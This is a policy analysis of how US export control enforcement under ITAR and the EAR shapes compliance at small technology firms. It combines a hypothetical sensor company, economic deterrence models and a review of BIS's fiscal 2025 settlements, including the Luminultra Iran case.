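# How Export Control Enforcement Affects Compliance at Small Technology Firms, and What It Implies for Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights

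## The rules, the agencies and what a small firm must do

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign people. The United States uses them to keep militarily useful items away from particular governments, companies and individuals. Two agencies run most of the system. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) controls weapons and other defense articles, and related services and technical data, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS focuses on "dual-use" items, such as advanced AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

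Whitcomb Selinsky's *Understanding Export Controls Regulated by the DDTC and BIS*, a law firm's overview, says that about 95% of exports need no license, citing the Commerce Department's trade website. But to find out whether a given sale needs one, a firm must work through the rules, and it does most of that work itself. It also decides whether to report its own mistakes. A large defense contractor has a department for this, while a small firm, defined in US trade statistics as one with fewer than 500 employees, may have one person who also does the shipping. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for $460 billion of US exports in 2019, according to US Chamber of Commerce figures that Whitcomb Selinsky cites, so the controls depend heavily on how such firms react to them.

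Suppose a company of 30 people makes sensors. Its main product is a gravity meter, which detects tiny variations in the Earth's gravity. Mining companies use such meters to look for ore, and navies can use them to navigate without satellites. The company also sells a plain temperature probe for industrial ovens. An operations manager handles the export paperwork along with their other work.

### Classifying the product

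The manager has to start with the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of defense articles, because the strictest rules apply to items on it. One of its 21 categories covers fire control, laser, imaging and guidance equipment, according to an appendix to *Export Controls* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A gravity meter built to guide a missile might belong in that category, while an ordinary survey instrument probably would not. If the manager cannot tell, the company can send DDTC a commodity jurisdiction request and get a binding answer. The answer matters even for a company with no foreign customers, because anyone in the business of making defense articles must register with DDTC, and making a single one counts as being in that business.

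If the meter is not on the Munitions List, the manager checks the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of dual-use items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which for gravity meters is 6A007. BIS controls 6A007 items for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism, according to *Steps for Using the EAR*, its official guide for exporters, which uses this entry as an example. The manager then looks up those reasons on the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. If the chart has an X for the buyer's country under any of those reasons, the sale needs a license unless an exception applies.

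The temperature probe matches no entry on the list, so it gets the label EAR99, a catch-all for unlisted items subject to the EAR.

The company may do all this itself, or it can ask BIS for a classification, which BIS has to give. If the company classifies the meter itself and gets it wrong, it still needs any license that the correct classification requires. The judgment is often technical, since many entries on the Commerce Control List depend on accuracy or other performance figures. In a company this size, the engineer who knows those figures has probably never read the list.

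### Checking the buyer

A license can also be required because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the product, and these requirements generally apply to EAR99 goods too. The best-known instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Each entry has its own license requirement. Some entries are limited to all or part of the Commerce Control List, while others cover "all items subject to the EAR", which BIS says includes EAR99 items. So the company can sell its oven probe to most factories abroad without a license, but it needs one to sell the same probe to a factory whose entry covers all items.

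Denial orders are stricter still, barring a named party from taking part in exports subject to the EAR. No license exception overrides the order, and BIS rarely authorizes a deal with a party under one.

A firm can check names fairly easily against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments and is a free download on BIS's *Enforcement* page. Checking ownership is much harder. In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended that rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, checking names will no longer be enough. A company that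 knows a listed party owns part of its customer will have to determine the percentage or, if it cannot, get whatever license the owner's listing would require.

The customer's intended use of the product also matters. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. A customer may turn down installation that normally comes with the product, or order 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. One official example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, the company can generally take the customer's word and has no duty to investigate. If there is one, the company must ask questions, and if the answers do not explain it, the company should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

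A company also cannot protect itself by avoiding information. BIS warns firms not to "self-blind", for instance by telling salespeople to keep customers from mentioning the real end use, and it usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm. If a salesperson hears at a trade fair that a batch of gravity meters will end up with a foreign navy, the company may count as knowing it, even if nobody tells the operations manager.

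When a sale needs a license, the manager first looks for a license exception, a standing permission for certain items, destinations and uses. The company must meet every condition of the exception, and exceptions generally do not apply when the license is required because of the buyer or the end use. If no exception fits, the company applies for a license or gives up the sale. An ITAR item needs a license or other approval from DDTC. DDTC will give a nonbinding advisory opinion beforehand on whether it would be likely to grant approval.

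### Technology, email and employees

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include any transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing the gravity meter's production drawings to a machine shop in Taiwan is therefore an export, though no physical item is shipped.

An export can also happen inside the company's own building. If the company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Technology here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company can release technology by letting the person inspect an item that reveals it or by discussing it with them. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* explains that a foreign person is anyone who is not a US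 citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee.

Say the company hires an engineer who was born in Iran, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in the United States on a visa. Under the EAR, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so showing this engineer the drawings is an export to Canada. Under the ITAR, it is also an export to Iran, because the release counts as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The engineer can still use a finished EAR-controlled meter in the laboratory without a license, as long as using it does not reveal the technology behind it.

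Controlling access to technical data may be the most awkward duty for a small company. A firm of thirty people tends to keep its files, including its drawings, on one shared drive. Whitcomb Selinsky lists email, unsecured cloud storage and overseas IT consultants among the ways technical data gets out by accident. To control access, the company has to know which files are controlled, who can open them, and the citizenship of staff and visitors. The EAR mostly doesn't cover technology that the company has already made public, but few firms publish their production drawings.

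The last step is paperwork. For many shipments, the company or its freight agent files export data electronically with the government. Entering the code for "No License Required" certifies that the shipment needs no license, so a wrong classification leads to an incorrect statement to the government. The company must also keep its records for five years. Failing to do so is itself a violation under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR that defines violations.

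### Mistakes and crimes

A company can break these rules without meaning to. The first violation that BIS defines is doing something the regulations prohibit or failing to do something they require, whether or not the company knows it. Other violations, such as evasion, depend on what the person knew or intended. Mondaq's *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach of Entity List Export Controls*, a legal alert on the affiliates rule, reports BIS guidance that the agency enforces the Entity List on a "strict liability" basis, meaning liability without fault. If our company ships a gravity meter without a license because the manager misread an entry, it is civilly liable. The size of the penalty still depends partly on what the firm knew.

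Criminal liability, by contrast, applies only to someone who acts "willfully". Officials told GAO that prosecutors have to prove that the defendant both knew the export needed a license and deliberately broke the law, and that this is hard to do without documents. Prosecutors therefore often bring other charges instead, such as fraud, espionage or sanctions violations, so counts of export-control prosecutions are probably too low even for the cases that reach court.

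### How officials respond

The Office of Export Enforcement, part of BIS, investigates apparent violations. Its penalty guidance states that many are isolated, come from an honest misreading of the rules, or involve only carelessness, and that a letter is often a sufficient response. The table lists the main responses BIS describes, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | When BIS uses it | What happens to the firm |
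|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | The evidence is too thin, there was no violation, or the conduct is too slight to pursue | BIS closes the case, unless new facts emerge |
| Warning letter | There may have been a violation, but it does not warrant a fine | The letter describes the apparent violation and urges compliance |
| Settlement without a fine | The conduct is too serious for a letter, but not egregious and without serious harm to national security | BIS suspends a denial order on conditions such as staff training |
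| Civil penalty | There was a violation and the conduct warrants a fine | The firm pays, though BIS can suspend or defer payment; it may also have to accept outside audits |
| Denial order | A fine alone would be too little | The firm loses some or all of its export privileges |
| Criminal referral | BIS judges that the case may merit prosecution | The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute; civil sanctions can follow as well |

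BIS can combine several of these and also revoke a firm's licenses. If it expects an imminent violation, it can issue a temporary denial order before any case is decided. Other agencies may also respond. The Defense Department, for example, can suspend a firm's right to government contracts over an export violation, which might hurt a small sensor company more than the fine.

A firm that discovers its own mistake can report it to BIS in a voluntary self-disclosure, which counts in the firm's favor when BIS decides on a penalty. On its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* page, BIS promises to answer disclosures of minor or technical violations with a warning or no-action letter within 60 days.

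DDTC handles civil cases under the ITAR. It learns of possible violations from firms' voluntary disclosures and from "directed disclosures", in which it asks a firm to explain something it has heard elsewhere. It also learns of them from end-use checks, in which US embassy staff check whether the foreign recipient and intended use match what the exporter declared. If DDTC decides to act, it usually sends the firm a proposed charging letter and negotiates a consent agreement, a settlement that typically combines a fine with compliance measures such as a special compliance officer or an external audit. A firm can contest the charges before an administrative law judge, but State Department officials told GAO that most prefer to settle to avoid publicity. DDTC can also debar a firm from ITAR trade.

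The Justice Department handles prosecutions, which neither agency can bring itself. US Attorney's Offices bring the cases, and the National Security Division supervises those that involve military or strategic technology. Under the ITAR, DDTC sends suspected espionage to the FBI and ordinary export crimes to Homeland Security Investigations. Other cases that involve national security go to both the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. If the investigators decline a case, DDTC can still pursue it as a civil matter.

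### Five ways a firm can respond

Suppose a foreign distributor orders ten gravity meters and will not name the final customer. The company could refuse to ship until it finds out, and apply for a license if it needs one. This is genuine compliance, in which the rules change what the firm ships, shares or sells. The company could instead have the distributor sign a form promising civilian use, file it and ship the meters. This is paper compliance, which produces documents without changing the firm's conduct. If nobody at the company has realized that the meter is a listed item, the sale may go through as an unknowing violation. Evasion is knowing violation with concealment, such as shipping the meters as "spare parts" through a third country. Finally, the company might decide that foreign sales are not worth the trouble and stop making them. This is exit, a term that also covers giving up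 a product, a location or a prospective employee to avoid the rules.

An outsider would struggle to tell which of these had happened. If no meters leave the country, the company may have complied or may have quit the market. If meters leave with "No License Required" on the filing, the manager may have made an honest mistake or may be lying, and the filing looks the same either way. The form in the folder doesn't settle the matter, because a firm that had questioned the distributor properly might hold an identical one. Whitcomb Selinsky notes that both agencies frequently reduce penalties for a firm with a functioning compliance program. This gives firms a reason to keep such folders whatever they do in practice, so an investigator would have to find out whether the program functions.

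Officials do not know much more, because most of their information comes from the firms. GAO found that voluntary disclosures made up on average 94% of the cases that DDTC's compliance office opened from fiscal year 2013 through 2021. A firm that does not notice its violations, or does not report them, is unlikely to appear in those cases. End-use checks add little information. In fiscal year 2021, DDTC started checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests, about 1.5%. It closed 256 checks that year, 77 of them (30%) with an unfavorable result. That share does not show how often exporters break the rules, since DDTC chooses many of its checks because something already looks wrong, and an unfavorable result can simply mean that the foreign party refused to cooperate or that nobody could confirm the order. These figures also cover only the ITAR, because GAO did not review items under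 the EAR.

BIS can close a case without deciding whether a firm committed a violation. A warning letter tells a firm that it may have committed one, and BIS states that neither a warning letter nor a no-action letter is a final decision on whether it did. A count of warning letters is therefore a count of suspected violations, and it can include firms that did nothing wrong.

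## What economic and regulatory theory predicts

In the standard economic model, set out in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a person commits an offense if the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment, is greater than what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it extends easily to a firm deciding whether to comply with export rules.

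### A small firm does the sums

Suppose the 30-person sensor company from the previous section earns $150,000 a year from selling gravity meters abroad. Following the rules would cost it $100,000 a year in staff time, legal advice and license applications, and most of that cost would be the same however few meters it sold. The penalty for a violation is $2 million, but the company only has $1 million. Suppose also that if the company complied, it would get all its licenses and lose no customers. All these figures are hypothetical.

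The company has three options. If it complies, it earns its $150,000 profit, *B*, minus the compliance cost, *C*, which leaves $50,000. If it stops exporting the meters, it earns nothing from them. If it violates, it earns *B* − *p* × min(*F*, *A*), where *p* is the chance of detection and min(*F*, *A*) is the amount it would actually pay if caught, the smaller of the penalty *F* and its assets *A*.

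At a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. Violating is then worth $130,000 on average, so a company that cared only about money would violate. Complying is more profitable only when the chance of detection is above 10%.

| Compliance cost | Chance of detection | Comply | Violate | Stop exporting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $130,000 | $0 | Violate |
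| $100,000 | 12% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 | Comply |
| $200,000 | 2% | −$50,000 | $130,000 | $0 | Violate |
| $200,000 | 20% | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | $0 | Stop exporting |

The calculation uses $1 million rather than $2 million because the company cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986) analyzed this problem for accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and so will take too many risks and too little care. The same reasoning applies to fines. A company that could pay the full $2 million would comply at any chance of detection above 5%, half the sensor company's threshold. If Congress raised the fine to $20 million, the sensor company's calculation would not change.

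Becker showed that if offenders are neutral about risk or dislike it, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. Fines only work this way up to the amount an offender can pay, so an agency that imposes huge fines on a few firms might deter large exporters but barely affect small ones.

The bottom half of the table assumes that compliance costs $200,000, which is more than the meters earn. The company would then not comply however likely detection was. It would violate the controls if the chance of detection was below 15% and give up the sales if it was higher. A competitor with ten times the controlled sales and enough assets to pay the fine would earn $1.5 million from those sales, so it could afford the same $200,000 and would comply whenever the chance of detection was above 10%. In practice, compliance costs rise somewhat with sales,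 but probably not tenfold. Tougher enforcement can therefore move a small firm straight from violating the controls to giving up the controlled sales, which would look like better compliance from outside.

### Mistakes and care

Many violations are unintentional. Shavell's model covers these too, because it concerns how much people spend to avoid causing accidental harm. It compares strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, with a negligence rule, under which they pay only if they were careless. Shavell proved that people start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under the negligence rule, because care then frees them from liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely.

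Suppose expert help with classification costs $60,000 a year and cuts the sensor company's yearly chance of a detected mistake from 10% to 5%. If the company is fined for every detected mistake, the help saves it an average of 5% of the $1 million it can pay, or $50,000 a year, and isn't worth buying. If BIS sends careful firms a letter instead of a fine, the help saves 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, and is worth buying. A firm that could pay $2 million would buy the help under either rule.

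Export law is somewhere between the two, since civil liability is strict but BIS and DDTC are often more lenient toward firms with a functioning compliance program. Shavell's result suggests that this leniency is especially useful for small firms, but it depends on officials being able to recognize real care. If they accept paperwork as proof, firms will buy the paperwork instead of taking care, because it is cheaper.

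### Prison and denial orders

The threat of prison isn't limited by a firm's assets, and Shavell lists it among the possible remedies. Becker measures the cost of a prison sentence as the earnings a person loses plus the money value they place on their freedom. At a 2% chance of detection, violating saves the sensor company $100,000 in compliance costs and adds $20,000 in expected fines, so prison would have to add more than $80,000 in expected cost to deter the owner. If every detected violation led to prison, the owner would have to value avoiding it at more than $4 million. If only one in ten did, the owner would have to value avoiding it at more than $40 million.

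In a small firm, the owner may both keep the profit from a shipment and approve it, so the threat of prison applies to the person who decides. In a large firm, the shareholders profit while an employee risks prison. But prosecutors have to prove that a defendant broke the law willfully, so the threat should reduce deliberate evasion more than it reduces violations caused by misreading the control list.

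A denial order takes away future earnings rather than cash, so it can hurt a firm that has no cash. If an order cost the sensor company $600,000 a year in other exports for ten years, the company would lose $6 million, ignoring interest. A 2% chance of that order is an expected loss of $120,000, which is more than the cost of complying. A company that sells almost everything at home would lose far less, and so would a company so close to bankruptcy that it has few future earnings.

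Governments could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve firms' decisions but may also keep out people with few assets who ought to take part. A minimum-asset rule for exporters would address small firms' inability to pay penalties by excluding those firms from exporting. Insurance works better if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set premiums accordingly. If the insurer can't, full coverage makes the firm less careful.

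### When a firm would report itself

A firm that finds a past violation must decide whether to report it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a risk-neutral violator reports when *r* ≤ *p* × *s*, where *r* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that the authorities find out anyway, and *s* is the sanction if they do.

The sensor company has a 2% chance of detection and $1 million to lose, so its expected loss from staying silent is $20,000. It should disclose only if the fine, the lawyers and the internal review together cost no more than that. A firm able to pay the full $2 million would be willing to spend up to $40,000, so limited assets also make a small firm less likely to report. If investigators were already looking at the sensor company's distributor, the chance of detection might be 50%, and the company would do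 better to report at any cost up to $500,000.

Theory therefore predicts that a calculating firm will disclose minor violations, for which BIS promises nothing worse than a letter, and violations that are likely to come out anyway. It will keep quiet about a serious violation that nobody else knows of. Even fewer firms will report if investigators often miss violations. If investigators miss half of them, for example, the company's $20,000 limit falls to $10,000. Risk-averse owners will be more willing to disclose. An owner whose savings are all in the company might pay well over $20,000 to remove a small chance of losing everything.

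Kaplow and Shavell mainly wanted to show why governments should welcome self-reporting. If the government sets the sanction for reporting equal to the expected sanction for staying silent, it deters violations as much as before, and investigators don't have to spend time on violators who have confessed. If it sets the sanction any lower, violating becomes more attractive, because a firm can break the rule and then confess for a smaller penalty.

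The model assumes that violators know what they have done. A firm that has misclassified its product for ten years has nothing to report until someone notices the mistake. The model also does not easily explain why ITAR exporters report as much as they do. Firms' own disclosures account for about 94% of the cases that DDTC's compliance office opens, which suggests that the office finds few violations by itself. If firms know this, the model predicts that they will mostly keep quiet unless reporting costs them very little. Perhaps they overestimate the risk of being caught, or report for reasons the model leaves out.

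### Duty, publicity and knowing the rule

The same puzzle appears in other fields. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports that firms comply with regulations much more often than deterrence theory predicts, even when enforcement seems remote. To test whether firms hear about penalties, the researchers chose eight serious environmental cases and had interviewers telephone 233 firms in the same industries. In one case, a Denver electroplating executive got 12 months in jail after ignoring 56 warnings. About 70% of the facilities surveyed had fewer than 100 employees.

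Only 42% of respondents recognized the case from their own industry, though 89% could name some penalty against another firm. And 63% said that hearing of such cases had led them to do something about their own compliance. Thornton and colleagues think most of the firms were already complying, so news of a penalty served less as a deterrent than as a reminder to check their procedures and a reassurance that complying was not foolish. Such firms may respond to the news without knowing how many others have been penalized. The study relies on firms' own accounts, so it may overstate their good intentions.

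Small firms seem to think about punishment more than large ones do. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers at 34 chemical and electroplating companies for *Motivating Management*. The electroplaters had a median of 32 employees, about the size of our sensor company. Ninety percent of them thought fines and jail were a powerful motivator for their industry. Sixty percent thought their only choices were to comply or be closed down, and 35% could name an electroplater that had gone out of business because of regulations or penalties. Most electroplaters did only what the law required, while many chemical companies went further to manage risk and protect their reputations.

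The firms with the least money were the most afraid of losing it, which is compatible with Shavell because the electroplaters also tended to think that inspectors would eventually catch them. The owner of a one-person shop said officials could easily detect things in the water, especially as no other business in the county used the same chemicals. When detection seems nearly certain, a penalty limited to the firm's assets is enough to deter the firm, and an owner may value the business at far more than its assets would sell for. Emailing a production drawing leaves no pollution to detect, and no inspector checks for it each year, so small exporters are probably less afraid.

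*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the Clean Water Act. The managers responded equally to larger fines and more likely fines, as Becker's model predicts for risk-neutral firms that can afford to pay, but their firm's past penalties and culture also mattered. A 1991 study of nursing homes by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, which Gunningham and colleagues cite, fits the deterrence model less well. It found almost no correlation between how well homes complied and how likely or severe their managers thought punishment would be.

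Firms may also comply because they fear bad publicity, which can drive away customers and damage goodwill among neighbors even when the fine is small. This fear probably matters less to small firms, since activists had paid little attention to the electroplaters. Most people wouldn't recognize the name of a gravity meter maker either, though its defense customers might care about bad publicity.

A firm may also break a rule because it does not know the rule exists. The OECD's list of reasons why compliance fails begins with failure to understand the law. A manager who has never heard of the Commerce Control List cannot weigh the penalty for ignoring it, so a larger penalty would not change the manager's behavior unless they heard about it. But ignorance can be partly a choice, because learning the rules takes time and money, and a calculating owner may not bother if detection is unlikely.

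*Trade controls and non-proliferation (2013)* argues that legal compliance only partly keeps sensitive technology out of weapons programs, and that exporters need to "over-comply", or do more than the law requires. A firm that cares only about expected penalties has no reason to do this, so over-compliance depends on other motives, such as not wanting the firm's sensors to end up in a missile.

### Mixing persuasion and punishment

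If some firms comply only when it is in their interest and others want to do the right thing, an agency that treats them all alike will handle many of them badly. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend starting with persuasion, punishing firms that take advantage of it, and forgiving them when they reform. John Scholz had derived this strategy, called "tit-for-tat", from game theory by treating regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. The firm and the agency can each gain in the short run by exploiting the other, but both do better when the firm complies and the agency is lenient than when the firm evades and the agency enforces strictly. Braithwaite reached the same advice through fieldwork, including visits to nursing homes that took expensive steps to comply although nobody would have prosecuted them for failing to.

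Ayres and Braithwaite think that punishing first is expensive, insults people who meant to comply, and encourages firms to hunt for loopholes, which officials then close with ever more detailed rules. But if an agency never punishes, firms that comply only if others have to will stop complying. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls in the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the 5% was credible. These percentages were his impression, and they could be quite different among exporters.

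The threat of sanctions works best if they escalate in steps. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes an "enforcement pyramid" with persuasion at the wide base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, loss of the license to do business. An agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air can rarely do so, and the station knows this. Having smaller sanctions as well lets the agency credibly threaten to get tougher. BIS's responses escalate in much the same way, from letters to denial orders.

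However, tit-for-tat only works if the agency can see what the firm did and will deal with the firm again. Mine inspectors return to the same mines, but BIS may never look at a small exporter, which can then cheat for years without moving up the enforcement pyramid.

Braithwaite offered the idea tentatively. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, but the data could not show whether those agencies got better results. In a later interview with The Regulatory Review, *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, Braithwaite said that how often regulators prosecute appears to be a weak predictor of compliance, and that prosecutions matter most when they support better regulation lower down the pyramid.

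### Predictions to test

These accounts lead to different expectations about what small exporters will do.

| Evidence | If firms mainly calculate | If duty, publicity or knowledge matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Higher maximum fines | Large firms comply more; small firms that could not pay the old fine hardly change | Firms of any size change little, unless news of the fines reminds or informs them |
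| More frequent checks | Small firms comply, or leave if compliance costs more than the sales earn | Firms improve mainly because inspectors teach them the rules |
| Free help with classification | More firms comply because it is cheaper, but evasion continues where it still pays | Unknowing violations fall sharply, even if enforcement stays the same |
| Self-disclosures | Firms report minor violations and ones that would come out anyway | Firms also report serious violations that nobody would have found |
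| Warning letters | Conduct improves only if the firm expects closer attention | Conduct improves because the firm now knows the rule or wants to put things right |
| Type of violation | Violations are commonest where profits are high and detection is unlikely | Violations are commonest among new exporters and under confusing rules |

Responsive regulation theory also predicts that warning letters will work better when firms have seen the agency follow them with harsher measures, and will gradually lose their effect if it never does.

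Concealment is probably the clearest sign of calculation, because a firm that does not know the rule has no reason to label a gravity meter as a spare part. Exit is harder to interpret, because a company that turns down a foreign engineer may have calculated that a license would cost too much, or may wrongly believe it needs one. If firms often give up sales or hires they could have kept at little cost, misunderstanding is the more likely explanation, and clearer rules would help more than lighter penalties.

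## Published enforcement cases: who is punished and how heavily

Published settlements give the most detailed picture of how exporters break the rules. They include the firm's name, a description of the sale, the amount the firm paid, and sometimes quotes from emails. This detail makes them a good place to start testing the theories, although they cover a small and unusual group of firms.

### How BIS sets a civil penalty

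BIS explains how it sets penalties in its guidance, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*. The director of the Office of Export Enforcement first decides whether a case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious, based mainly on whether the firm acted willfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much the export could harm national security or foreign policy. That decision and whether the firm voluntarily disclosed the violation together set a ceiling on the "base penalty" for each violation.

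In an egregious case, the ceiling depends on the legal maximum. That maximum is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to House subcommittee testimony by David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). The table shows the ceilings if our sensor company ships one $50,000 gravity meter without a license, and if a large firm ships $10 million of equipment.

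| Type of case | Base penalty | $50,000 shipment | $10 million shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Up to half the value | $25,000 | $5 million |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | Up to the full value | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | Up to half the legal maximum | $187,000 | $10 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to the legal maximum | $374,000 | $20 million |

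If neither firm disclosed, a finding that the case is egregious doubles the ceiling for the large shipment but raises it more than sevenfold for the gravity meter, because the fixed sum of $374,000 applies to any sale worth less than about $187,000. For a small firm that mostly makes small sales, the possible penalty therefore depends more on evidence of what its managers knew than on the price of its goods.

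BIS then adjusts the base penalty. It can reduce the penalty if the firm fixed the problem, cooperated unusually well, or would probably have received a license had it applied. It can raise the penalty, up to the legal maximum, if the firm found a significant violation and chose not to disclose it. A compliance program can raise or lower the penalty, depending on its quality. BIS may also consider whether the firm is a small business and whether it had exported before, but the guidance sets no specific discount for either. If a firm has limited ability to pay, BIS can suspend or defer the fine.

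The guidance is fairly lenient when one mistake leads to several violations. A manager who misclassifies the gravity meter could commit three violations with one shipment, by exporting without a license and making two false statements on the export filing. BIS says it generally charges only one violation per export and will take into account whether many violations came from a single mistake.

BIS set the current ceilings for non-egregious cases in September 2024. Before then, it capped the base penalty at $125,000 if the firm had disclosed the violation and $250,000 if it had not. The rule that removed these caps, *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), gives the example of a $100 million transaction. For a firm that disclosed it, the rule raised the maximum base penalty from $125,000, which BIS thought too little to make companies invest in compliance, to $50 million.

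This change was aimed at large exporters and may have helped some small ones. When a firm had not disclosed a violation, the old rules rounded the sale's value up to the top of its bracket, so a $100,000 sale had a base penalty of $170,000. The ceiling for that sale is now $100,000. BIS also said it prefers non-monetary penalties for low-value violations with few aggravating factors.

But BIS stopped letting firms spend part of a suspended fine on improving their compliance programs. It also dropped its published percentage discounts, such as up to 25% for a first violation, because firms had wrongly assumed they were entitled to them. An owner can now work out the maximum fine but not the likely one.

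### What BIS did in fiscal 2025

BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025 and imposed $108 million in civil penalties, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Most of these actions had little to do with technology firms. Twenty-nine were denial orders against people already convicted of crimes, and 21 of those involved guns, ammunition or gun parts, mostly smuggled to Mexico. Thirteen were temporary denial orders or changes to them, mainly against Russian airlines, and the remaining 11 were settlements.

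One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for 88% of the year's settlement total. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to a penalty of $95 million. The other nine fines totaled $12.8 million, and one settlement involved no fine. The median of the ten fines was about $1.1 million. Criminal penalties were similarly concentrated. Cadence's criminal fine made up 93% of the fines that courts imposed in BIS cases that year, and one man convicted in a case about helicopter parts accounted for 86% of the forfeitures.

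BIS issued 455 warning letters, about 41 for every settlement it reached, and its report does not name the recipients. It also detained goods 705 times, seized them 232 times, and completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all of them after shipment. These checks might reveal that a foreign distributor has passed on a gravity meter, but they are unlikely to reveal that somebody emailed the drawings.

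None of these figures gives the chance of detection, *p* in the previous section's model. Calculating it would require knowing how many violations occurred, including those BIS never heard about.

### Penalties compared with the value of the exports

BIS's annual report gives the value of the exports in eight of the 11 settlements. The table adds M&M Wireless, which paid no fine.

| Firm | Violations | Export value | Civil penalty | Penalty ÷ value | Penalty per violation | Did the firm disclose? |
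|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas Automation | 42 | $29,254 | $1,500,000 | 51 | $36,000 | Apparently not in time |
| Luminultra | 2 | $33,661 | $685,051 | 20 | $343,000 | Apparently not |
| Cadence | 61 | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 | $1.56 million | Apparently not |
| Indium | 11 | $96,506 | $180,000 | 1.9 | $16,000 | Unclear |
| Unicat | 3 | $391,183 | $391,183 | 1.0 | $130,000 | Unclear |
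| Andritz | 36 | $3.15 million | $1.58 million | 0.50 | $44,000 | Yes |
| Integra | 94 | $6.68 million | $3.3 million | 0.49 | $35,000 | Yes |
| GlobalFoundries | 74 | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 0.03 | $7,000 | Yes |
| M&M Wireless | 94 | Not given | None | – | – | Unclear |

The entries for Luminultra and Cadence are inferred from the size of their penalties. Both penalties were well over half the legal maximum, and half is the most the base penalty can be when a firm discloses an egregious case.

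Luminultra, which makes water-testing equipment and has about 40 employees, is the only clearly small firm in the table. M&M Wireless settled alongside three people who share the name Latif, so it is probably a small family business. Haas, Cadence and GlobalFoundries are large, and Andritz belongs to a large engineering group. BIS's annual report does not give staff numbers, so it doesn't show whether Integra, Indium and Unicat have fewer than 500 employees.

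The penalties range from 3% of the value of the exports to 51 times that value, partly because some of the goods were very cheap. The highest ratio was in the case of Haas, which makes computer-controlled machine tools. The case concerned spare parts, such as gearboxes and battery kits, worth about $700 per violation. According to BIS's *Order*, Haas supplied them to distributors for customers in China and Russia who were already on the Entity List. BIS imposed about a tenth of the legal maximum, which was over $15 million for the 42 violations. Haas paid almost exactly as much per violation as Integra, whose penalty was only half the value of its exports.

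Haas also had to pay $1,044,781 in a separate settlement with the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions. The settlement was for supplying blocked Russian companies with spare parts, authorization codes and one machine (OFAC, 2025). Haas had reported the matter to OFAC but got no credit for a voluntary disclosure, apparently because BIS was already investigating, as LexBlog noted. A small exporter that discovers a problem after investigators do may be too late to get credit for disclosing it.

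### What Luminultra's staff knew

Luminultra paid $343,000 per violation, nearly ten times as much as Haas, for selling three instruments and 25 test kits to a distributor in Tehran. The penalty was more than 90% of the legal maximum. BIS's *Settlement Agreement* quotes company emails that make the reason for the high penalty clear.

The Iranian distributor negotiated with Luminultra for over a year. It asked for a discount because of sanctions, told Luminultra to keep its name off every document, and asked for an invoice that understated the price. An employee told the vice president of sales that the order was for Iran and that the requests sounded "slightly shady". Luminultra refused to falsify the invoice but shipped the goods anyway, and its export filing named a freight company in Dubai as the final recipient. It also gave the distributor Canadian bank details so that the payment would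 avoid US banks.

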